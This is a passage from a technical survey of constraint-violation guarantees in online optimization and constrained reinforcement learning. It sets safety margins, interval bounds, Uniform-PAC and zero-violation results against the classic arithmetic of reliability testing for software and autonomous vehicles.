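A margin can be used only if at least one action satisfies the stricter constraint in every round. Slater's condition, in the form that *Distributed Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2023) gives for changing constraints, guarantees such an action if its slack $\varepsilon$ is at least $m$. Because the constraints are convex, mixing a fraction $m/\varepsilon$ of this cautious action into the best safe action gives an action that keeps the margin. If losses vary by at most 1 over the action set, the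 mixture adds at most $m/\varepsilon$ to the loss per round.

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $m = 0.1$, the margin can increase regret by as much as 0.2 per round, or 200,000 over a million rounds. Without the margin, regret is of order 1,000. Keeping the increase to 1,000 would require a margin of 0.0005, but the limit on failures would then be two million, twice the number of rounds.

Margins work much better when the total violation is small. If the total never exceeds 1, a margin of 0.1 limits the learner to ten failures, however long it runs. If the total is smaller than the margin, the learner never breaks the real constraint.

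Engineers use the same kind of margin when they build a bridge to carry more than its expected load. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this is harder with software. A bridge responds smoothly to an identifiable stress, whereas a program may fail on one combination of inputs and work on all similar ones. The constraint functions here change smoothly, so the margin argument is valid for them. But a margin protects people only if the function measures the real hazard, and a formula for distance to an obstacle may not do that if the camera has missed the obstacle.

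### What the bound does not assume

The violation bound requires much weaker assumptions than an engineer's failure rate does. Its standard assumptions do not include any about how often hazards occur or whether the future will resemble the past.

A failure rate depends on stable conditions. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the widely used model for failures on demand assumes that every demand has the same probability of failure, independently of the others. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, define reliability over a stated period and under stated operating conditions, and add that average benchmark accuracy does not measure it. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

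A simple example shows how much stability helps. Let the actions be the numbers from 0 to 1, with cost $-x$ in every round and the constraint $x \leq u_t$ in round $t$. The limits $u_t$ are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The projection method always plays the lowest limit seen so far, so after the first round it violates the constraint only when the new limit is lower than all earlier ones. Each of the first $t$ limits is equally likely to be the lowest, so the probability of a violation in round $t$ is exactly $1/t$.

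By round one billion, the probability of failure is one in a billion, and the learner has failed about 21 times on average. Without the assumption about random draws, we know only that the total violation is at most 1, which would allow a tiny violation in every round. Stable conditions therefore let us calculate both quantities a safety target needs, the number of failures and the probability of failure in a given round. If conditions change, both figures may be wrong, but the total violation is still at most 1.

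The violation bound can also be smaller when the constraints change slowly. *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* gives a bound of order $\sqrt{T\delta} + T\delta$ for constraints that change by at most $\delta$ per round. With $\delta = 10^{-9}$ and a billion rounds, this is about 2, ignoring constants, or about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ per round. With $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the per-round bound levels off at about one in a million and never reaches one in a billion.

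### Testing for very low failure rates

A manufacturer that relies on stable conditions still has to show that the failure rate is low enough. If a system fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability that it runs for $N$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda N}$. This probability is 5% when $\lambda$ is about $3/N$, so $N$ hours without a failure support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most $3/N$.

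Testing against a target of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour takes about three billion hours without failure, or 342,000 years on one machine. A fleet of 1,000 airplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take 1,000 years. The required testing grows in proportion to $1/r$, much more slowly than the $1/r^2$ of a square-root violation bound, but it is still far from practical for the strictest targets.

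Butler and Finelli of NASA made this argument in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A test that stops at the first failure would last about 1.1 million years on average with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. A single failure is weak evidence, so to distinguish this software reliably from software that fails ten times as often, they would have to wait for three failures, which takes 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

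Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year using Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with prior beliefs. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, the probability that a system survives another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

The observer therefore needs a billion hours without failure to believe that the system has an even chance of surviving the next billion. The random-limit learner follows exactly the same formula, with rounds in place of hours. After $t_0$ rounds, its chance of going another $t$ rounds without failing is $t_0/(t_0+t)$, whether or not it has failed before.

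Reasons for confidence in a system before testing reduce the testing needed, but only if they are very strong. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if engineers want a median time to failure of a million hours and can test for only a thousand, they essentially have to believe the system will achieve that before testing begins. Methods that combine prior knowledge with test results are still used for autonomous vehicles. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) lists one designed to avoid overly optimistic conclusions.

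### Why fixing faults is not enough

Engineers usually repair the faults they find during testing, so the failure rate falls. Littlewood and Strigini give data for a command and control system that had failed 40 times after 6,380 units of running time and 130 times after 74,364. At every point in their table, the number of failures is close to half the square root of the running time. Failures therefore accumulated about as fast as a square-root bound allows violations to. If the pattern continued, making the average time between failures a million times longer would take a trillion times as much testing.

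This is only one program, but Littlewood and Strigini consistently saw the same diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early, and the remaining faults cause failures more and more rarely. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long period without failures before they can trust the repaired program.

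Using several programs instead of one doesn't remove the problem. If three separately written programs each failed on one input in a million, and their failures were independent, a majority vote among them would fail on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program and a million test inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

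### What has changed since 1993

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, concluded that the basic message of their earlier paper still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the simulator and the software that judges the results are correct. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the common reading that the earlier paper had set one numerical limit for all systems, since a few lines of code in a reactor's protection system are much easier to verify than an air traffic control network.

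The same arithmetic applies to autonomous cars. The research organization RAND calculated that human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

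Measuring the rate more precisely takes longer. By one calculation, it requires 8.8 billion miles of driving, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. A contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objected that 100,000 cars driving one hour a day, 250 days a year, could cover that distance in 14 years. But those cars would be on public roads with people in them, so the public would bear the risk while the evidence was being collected.

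*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, applies the calculation to individual trials. If no trial fails, 29 trials are enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1, but showing that it is at most 0.001 takes 2,995 trials. The framework also requires evaluators to set the acceptable rate before the test, so that they cannot adjust it to fit the result.

Systems that keep learning are harder to test than any of these. The $3/N$ rule assumes a constant failure rate, but a learner's behavior changes after every round. Butler and Finelli point out that if the failure probability varies over time, testers have to estimate it separately at each point, which takes even more testing. A company could freeze the learner and test it, but the results would not cover what the learner does once it starts adapting again.

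### Asking less of the software

Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that no complex program has to meet an extreme target. Under British nuclear power guidelines at the time, engineers could not assume a failure probability below $10^{-4}$ per demand for safety-critical software, so separate protection systems had to provide the rest of the safety. Testing can support a claim of this size. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a requirement of 10,000 to 100,000 test demands for 99% confidence, if the tests are independent.

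For a learner, such a system might be a shutdown valve that acts whenever the learner breaks the constraint. If the valve fails on one demand in 10,000, the 1,000 full violations in the running example would lead to 0.1 unprotected violations on average. But a stuck valve stays stuck until someone repairs it. If all 1,000 violations come in one burst, the valve will most likely stop every one, but there is about a 1 in 10,000 chance that it will stop none.

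## Which stronger guarantees exclude which clusters?

A bound on the total violation does not determine when violations occur, so researchers have proposed guarantees that also restrict the size, number or spacing of violations. Each excludes some of the clusters from the earlier sections but comes with more regret or stronger assumptions.

### Squaring the violations

Yuan and Lamperski bound both the regret and the sum of *squared* violations by order $\sqrt{T}$ for a constraint that is fixed and known in advance. If this sum is at most 1,000 in the running example, the learner can commit 1,000 full violations or 100,000 violations of 0.1.

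A squared sum sounds stricter than the positive-part sum, but at the same rate of growth it is weaker. No violation exceeds $F$, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t^2 \leq F\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t,$$

and any $\sqrt{T}$ bound on the positive-part sum also gives a $\sqrt{T}$ bound on the squares. In the other direction, a $\sqrt{T}$ bound on the squares limits the positive-part sum only to order $T^{3/4}$. Both bounds permit 1,000 full violations in a row. A designer who accepts regret of order $T^{3/4}$ can reduce the squared sum to order $T^{1/4}$, which leaves room for about 32 full violations in a million rounds.

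The same paper also bounds the size of each violation. If the first action exceeds the constraint by at most order $T^{-1/6}$, so does every later action, provided the run is long enough and the slope of the constraint changes smoothly. Ignoring constants, the bound is 0.1 for a million rounds and 0.01 for a trillion. The condition on the first action is easy to meet here because a learner that knows the constraint can look for a safe action before it starts.

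The limit is possible because the multiplier has no memory. After each round, the algorithm sets it to the current violation divided by a small constant, instead of adding up past violations, so a large violation causes a large correction immediately. In the one-variable example with cost $-x$ and constraint $x \leq 0$, one permitted choice of settings gives the update

$$x_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}x_t + \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

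In a run of a million rounds, a learner that starts at 1/2 is below 0.003 by the tenth round. It then settles at 0.002 and violates the constraint by that amount until the end. Its total violation is about 2,000, the same as for the simple multiplier method, whose violations all fell in the first 2,600 rounds. The sum of squared violations is about 4 for this learner and about 1,800 for the multiplier method.

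### Limits on every interval

An *interval bound* limits the total violation in every interval $I$ of consecutive rounds to $C\sqrt{|I|}$, where $|I|$ is the number of rounds in the interval. A burst of $w$ full violations is itself an interval, so $wF \leq C\sqrt{w}$, and therefore

$$w \leq \left(\frac{C}{F}\right)^2.$$

With $C = 10$ and $F = 1$, the interval bound limits any burst of full violations to 100 rounds, however many safe rounds came before it. An anytime bound with the same constant would permit about 316,000 full violations in a row after a billion safe rounds.

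The bound also lets an operator judge recent performance over a fixed window. With $C = 1$, the average violation over any 10,000 rounds is at most 0.01. Under an anytime bound, the same assurance after a million rounds requires a window of about 105,000 rounds, and the required window grows as more rounds pass. Small violations can still last a long time, since a violation of $\varepsilon$ in every round can continue for $(C/\varepsilon)^2$ rounds. Short bursts can also recur if the safe periods between them are long enough.

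Bechavod, Lu and Roth (2025), in *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints*, prove a bound of this form for a forecaster and many decision makers. In each round, the forecaster predicts an uncertain state, such as electricity demand. Each decision maker treats the prediction as correct and picks the best action that appears to meet its constraints. The designer chooses subsequences of rounds, and the forecaster keeps its predictions nearly unbiased over the rounds in each subsequence when a decision maker takes a given action. The constraints are linear in the state, so the prediction errors largely cancel, and the total violation on a subsequence $S$ is of order $\sqrt{|S|}$ up to logarithmic factors. Regret on $S$ has the same order.

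The bound depends on the number of subsequences only through its logarithm. A run of a million rounds contains about 500 billion intervals, but the natural logarithm of that number is about 27. An earlier algorithm's bound grew in proportion to the number of subsequences, which made it useless for covering all intervals.

Even so, the logarithmic factors loosen the bound considerably. With one decision maker, ten actions, one constraint, 99% confidence, and every omitted constant set to 1, the bound excludes no clusters in intervals shorter than about 75,000 rounds. It also requires that in each subsequence some action meets the constraints with a margin of about $|S|^{-1/4}$, or 0.1 for 10,000 rounds. Without a margin, both violation and regret rise to order $T^{2/3}$.

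Bechavod and colleagues bound a sum in which slack can cancel violations. This cancellation matters less here than it does over a whole run, because the bound applies to the burst on its own and slack before or after the burst cannot offset it. Slack within an interval can still cancel violations, so Aggarwal's alternating sequence of −1 and +1 would still satisfy the bound.

A subsequence can include rounds that aren't consecutive, such as all rounds with a heat-wave warning, if the forecaster sees the warning before making its prediction. A bound on that subsequence would limit violations in the rounds that matter most, although 500 such rounds would be too few for the bound to exclude anything.

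### A maximum number of misses

Engineers of real-time systems often limit the number of failures in a sliding window. A motor controller, for example, may tolerate an occasional late update but lose control after several in a row. Bernat, Burns and Llamosi studied such limits in 2001, including a rule that permits at most $m$ misses in any $K$ consecutive deadlines.

With $m = 3$ and $K = 100$, no burst can last more than three rounds. But three misses in every hundred rounds can continue forever, which adds up to 30,000 in a million rounds. Neither this rule nor a sublinear total implies the other. Requiring both is more useful, because the 1,000 full violations in the running example would then have to spread over at least 33,000 rounds.

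The rule ignores the size of a miss, so a designer has to decide how large a violation must be to count as one. A learner that faces new constraints can't guarantee an arbitrarily small $m$. If the environment can predict the next action, the construction behind Sinha and Vaze's lower bound forces $d$ violations in a row in $d$ dimensions, each at least $1/(4\sqrt{d})$ of the cap. With 100 dimensions, the learner could miss 100 consecutive rounds, each by at least 2.5% of the cap.

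### Finitely many large violations

PAC (*probably approximately correct*) guarantees limit how often a learner makes errors above some size. An ordinary PAC bound fixes that size, $\varepsilon$, in advance, so the learner can still make errors of $\varepsilon/2$ in every round. Many PAC algorithms do stop improving once they are within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy.

Dann and colleagues proposed *Uniform-PAC*, which covers all error sizes at once. If $N_\varepsilon$ is the number of errors larger than $\varepsilon$ in an unlimited run, the guarantee is that

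$$N_\varepsilon \leq p(1/\varepsilon) \quad \text{for every } \varepsilon > 0$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $p$ is a polynomial that may also depend on the size of the problem and on $\log(1/\delta)$. For violations, this excludes the schedule in which ever longer bursts return forever, because that schedule contains infinitely many full violations. It also forces the violations to tend to zero.

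If $N_\varepsilon \leq C/\varepsilon^{\alpha}$, the $n$-th largest violation is at most $(C/n)^{1/\alpha}$. So the guarantee limits the sorted sizes of the violations, but not the order in which they occur. With $C = 1{,}000$, a learner could be safe for a billion rounds and then commit 1,000 full violations in a row, though it could do this only once.

Most existing algorithms with regret bounds don't satisfy Uniform-PAC, because they never stop returning to bad actions. They add a bonus for uncertainty to each action's estimated reward and choose the action with the highest total. The usual bonus is proportional to $\sqrt{\log(T)/n}$, where $T$ is the number of episodes so far and $n$ is the number of times the learner has tried the action. If the learner stops trying an action, its bonus keeps growing until the learner chooses it again. Dann and colleagues use a bonus of about $\sqrt{\log\log(n)/n}$,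 which changes only when the learner tries the action, so the learner can permanently stop choosing a bad action.

An algorithm that permanently drops bad actions may also drop the best action in a small fraction of runs, so its expected regret is not sublinear in some bandit problems.

*A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) extended the guarantee to constrained Markov decision processes. Its algorithm uses the same kind of bonus and, like Müller and colleagues' method, adds terms that damp oscillations in the policy and multiplier. These terms shrink over time, so the algorithm doesn't need to know the number of episodes in advance. Some policy must satisfy the constraints strictly, but the learner doesn't have to know that policy.

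The number of violations above $\varepsilon$ is at most of order $\varepsilon^{-7}$. This gives a bound of order $K^{6/7}$ on the positive-part sums for reward and constraint over $K$ episodes, or about 0.14 per episode after a million episodes if we ignore constants. For a problem with five states, five actions, five steps per episode and slack of 1, the main factors in the bound on the count multiply to about $2 \times 10^{28}$ episodes with violations above 0.1. In a simple test problem, Kitamura and colleagues found that the algorithm converged while the baselines oscillated or failed to converge.

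### A falling limit on every round

The *uniform last-iterate* guarantee of Liu and colleagues restricts the order of errors too. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the shortfall $\Delta_t$ of the action or policy in round $t$ satisfies

$$\Delta_t \leq L(t) \quad \text{for every } t,$$

where $L(t)$ falls like a power of $1/t$, up to logarithmic factors. If $L(t) = 1/\sqrt{t}$, the learner cannot choose an action that is worse than the best by more than 0.01 after round 10,000, or by more than 0.001 after round one million. This rules out a large error after a long period of good performance.

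The limit cannot fall faster than order $t^{-1/2}$ and still hold in every bandit problem. If it did, the shortfalls would add up to less than order $\sqrt{T}$, and no algorithm achieves regret that low in the worst case.

*Elimination* algorithms reach this rate up to logarithmic factors. They play all actions that could still be the best and permanently discard an action once the data show that it is worse. Ignoring constants, the limit for one of them with $K$ actions is

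$$\sqrt{\frac{K\log(Kt/\delta)}{t}}.$$

With ten actions and $\delta = 0.01$, this bound is about 0.014 in round one million. But it is above 1 for roughly the first 117 rounds, so it allows the worst possible choice in every one of them. In a clinical trial, the patients who enrol first bear this risk.

Optimistic algorithms, which choose the action with the highest estimate plus bonus, cannot achieve the best falling limit. With the $\log t$ bonus, they return to bad actions forever. With the $\log\log n$ bonus, they return only finitely many times, but the last return can come very late. Liu and colleagues analyze two actions with fixed rewards that differ by $\Delta$. An elimination algorithm drops the worse action after order $\Delta^{-2}$ rounds, whereas the optimistic algorithm can still play it after order $\Delta^{-4}$ rounds. For a difference of 0.01, that is 10,000 rounds compared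 with 100 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. This optimistic algorithm satisfies Uniform-PAC at a nearly optimal rate, so Uniform-PAC does not imply the best falling limit.

Optimistic algorithms typically have lower regret at first, so a designer who wants late reliability has to accept more early mistakes. Liu and colleagues' algorithm for reinforcement learning also requires a lot of computation, because it examines every deterministic policy. A problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode has about $3 \times 10^{17}$ of them.

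All these limits apply to lost reward in a problem that never changes. A related result covers violations of constraints that change over time. According to *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, Kolev and colleagues proved in 2023 that the violation in round $t$ can stay below order $1/\sqrt{t}$, with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, if the constraints change by at most order $1/t$ between rounds and the safe set meets some further conditions. The constraints therefore have to change less and less as the rounds go on. With a change of exactly $1/t$, a constraint can move by 0.01 around round 100 but only by a millionth around round one million.

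### Near-constant totals and the first episodes

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) introduces FlexDOME, an algorithm whose positive-part sum of violations over $T$ episodes is, with high probability, constant up to logarithmic factors. The tradeoff is a regret bound of order $T^{5/6}$, which is about 100,000 for a million episodes, ignoring constants.

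FlexDOME gives the learner a stricter constraint than the real one and reduces the extra margin over time. Kim and Lee's margin only had to balance the violations in total, but this one has to cover the possible error in each episode separately. Zuo and colleagues prove that

$$v_t \leq \max(\text{error}_t - \text{margin}_t,\, 0),$$

where the error comes from imperfect learning and optimization. Up to logarithmic factors, the error shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/6}$. The margin shrinks at that rate too, but with a larger constant and sufficient logarithmic factors, so it eventually covers nearly all of the error. The margin also costs reward in every episode, and adding up $t^{-1/6}$ over $T$ episodes gives the regret of order $T^{5/6}$.

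This argument does not cover the first episodes. Early in the run, the margin may be larger than the slack of the safest policy, in which case no policy can satisfy the stricter constraint. The proof therefore assumes a full violation in every episode before some episode $C''$. The violation cap is $H$, the number of steps per episode, so these episodes contribute

$$(C'' - 1)H$$

to the bound. The contribution counts as constant because $C''$ does not depend on $T$, but $C''$ is of order $(H^3C_B)^3\log^{3/2}(H^3C_B)$, where $C_B$ depends on the size of the problem. With five steps per episode and $C_B$ as low as 1, this is about 21 million episodes. In a run of a million episodes, the bound would permit a full violation in every one.

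The opening phase lasts until the margin has fallen to half the available slack. Since the margin shrinks like $t^{-1/6}$, halving the slack makes the phase about 64 times as long.

FlexDOME did much better in simulation. Zuo and colleagues tested it on random problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps per episode. When the safety threshold was random, FlexDOME kept violations near zero throughout, while the two competing methods oscillated and accumulated more violation. But Zuo and colleagues multiplied the margin by $10^{-5}$ because the theoretical one was too cautious. The theorem does not cover this smaller margin, so the good early results are evidence about the tuned algorithm rather than the proof.

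### Guarantees for the final policy

Many systems learn in a simulator and then run with a fixed policy, so the safety of that final policy matters more than the number of violations during training. Older guarantees for primal-dual methods cover only a *mixture* of all training policies, from which the operator draws one at random. The mixture can satisfy the constraint on average even if some of its policies violate it badly.

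*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method that returns a single policy whose violation and loss of reward are both at most of order $\varepsilon$ after order $\varepsilon^{-6}$ gradient evaluations. The method adds a squared penalty for violations and changes the multiplier only slightly when the policy is well within the limit, which helps to prevent oscillation. In each iteration, a solver searches for a policy that nearly maximizes the penalized reward, and the guarantee does not cover the policies it tries along the way.

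*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, September 2026) proves a similar result for a learner that must explore an unknown environment. For problems with few states, it reduces the required number of episodes from order $\varepsilon^{-14}$ to order $\varepsilon^{-6}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants, that is a million episodes instead of 100 trillion. The approach also works for very large numbers of states if a limited set of features describes the rewards and transitions. The $\varepsilon^{-6}$ rate requires reusing all past data. With fresh data in every iteration, the bound rises to order $\varepsilon^{-10}$, even if the policy class can represent every update exactly.

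Both results permit any cluster of violations during training, so they offer little protection to people near a robot that learns in the real world. They also permit an endless series of small violations after training. A fixed policy might exceed the limit by an average of 0.01 per episode, for a total of 10,000 over a million episodes. If the problem has enough slack, a designer can prevent this by training with a limit that is stricter by at least the guaranteed error.

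### Zero violation

The strongest guarantee is $v_t = 0$ in every round. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* achieves it for constraints whose value changes by at most $\delta$ per round at any action. In its simplest algorithm, the learner minimizes the previous cost subject to $g_{t-1}(x) + \delta \leq 0$ and plays the result $x_t$. The next constraint can be higher by at most $\delta$, so

$$g_t(x_t) \leq g_{t-1}(x_t) + \delta \leq 0.$$

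This requires the learner to know $\delta$, see the whole constraint function after each round, and start with a safe action. For every constraint, some action must also have enough slack to absorb the change.

A second algorithm uses a multiplier instead of solving a constrained problem in every round. The learner solves the constrained problem once to find a good starting multiplier, which avoids a burst of violations in the early rounds. It then raises the multiplier in large steps when the action comes within $\delta$ of the limit, before a violation occurs, and lowers it in small steps when the action is farther inside.

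The second algorithm needs less computation than the first, but its regret bound is larger for general convex costs. With a total change $V$ of 100 over a million rounds, the first algorithm's bound is about 46,000, as in the earlier example. The second's is of order $V^{1/7}T^{6/7}$, or about 268,000, ignoring constants. If the costs are strongly convex, both algorithms achieve regret of order $\sqrt{VT}$, or 10,000.

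If the constraint jumps by $J > \delta$, the simplest algorithm violates it by at most $J - \delta$, and the learner accounts for the new constraint in the next round. But a series of such jumps can cause a series of violations.

In reinforcement learning with a fixed but unknown environment, an algorithm can have zero violation in every episode and still achieve regret of order $\sqrt{K}$. Kitamura and colleagues list two linear-programming methods with this guarantee. Both start from a policy that the designer already knows is safe.

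### Why an adversary defeats the per-round limits

Each of these per-round limits relies on an assumption that makes the next constraint predictable. Yuan and Lamperski assume the learner knows the constraint, Liu and colleagues assume the problem never changes, and *Safety in the Face of Adversity* assumes the constraint changes slowly. FlexDOME's late episodes are safe because the environment stays the same and the learner has had time to learn it.

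None of this helps against an environment that can reveal a new constraint at any time. In the coin-flip example, the violation in the chosen round $\tau$ is at least half the cap with probability at least 1/2, whatever the learner plays. A limit below half the cap at round $\tau$ would therefore be exceeded in at least half of all runs. Since $\tau$ can be any round, the limit can never drop below half the cap, however long the learner has been safe.

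Guarantees that leave room for a surprise can still hold. An interval bound is compatible with the coin flip if $C$ is at least $F$. A limit on the number of large violations is possible too, even if the constraints are adversarial. Consider the projection method, or any other learner that plays only actions that satisfy every constraint so far. If it commits a violation of at least $\varepsilon$ in some round, its action is at least $\varepsilon/G$ away from every action that remains safe. All its later actions come from that remaining set. The actions that cause violations of at least $\varepsilon$ are therefore all at least $\varepsilon/G$ apart, and only a limited number of such points fit into the action set:

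$$N_\varepsilon \leq \left(1 + \frac{2GD}{\varepsilon}\right)^d.$$

This holds for every $\varepsilon$ at once and in every run, so it is a version of Uniform-PAC without the failure probability. In two dimensions, the learner commits at most nine full violations and at most 441 violations of a tenth of the cap, however long it runs. In ten dimensions, the second limit is about 17 trillion. The environment still determines when these violations occur.

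| Guarantee | What it excludes | What it still permits | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared sum of order $\sqrt{T}$ | full violations in more than order $\sqrt{T}$ rounds | order $\sqrt{T}$ full violations in a row | fixed, known constraint |
| Single-step limit of order $T^{-1/6}$ | large violations in long runs | small violations in every round | also a nearly safe first action and a smooth constraint |
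| $C\sqrt{\lvert I\rvert}$ in every interval | full violations for more than $(C/F)^2$ rounds in a row | short bursts at any time | large logarithmic factors and an action with a margin in the known result, which bounds the cancelling sum |
| At most $m$ misses in any $K$ rounds | more than $m$ misses in a row | $m$ misses in every $K$ rounds, forever | $m \geq d$ for $K \geq d$ if an adversary can predict the actions |
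| Uniform-PAC | large violations that keep returning | one long burst at any time | unchanging environment, regret of order $K^{6/7}$ with constraints |
| Uniform last-iterate | large errors late in the run | large errors early in the run | unchanging problem, covers reward only |
| Near-constant total (FlexDOME) | long bursts after the opening phase | full violations throughout the opening phase | unchanging environment with slack, regret of order $T^{5/6}$ |
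| Last-iterate result for the final policy | a final policy with a violation well above $\varepsilon$ | any violations during training | order $\varepsilon^{-6}$ episodes or gradient evaluations |
| Zero violation with slow changes | all violations | none, unless the constraint jumps by more than $\delta$ | known $\delta$, safe first action, slack in every round, higher regret |
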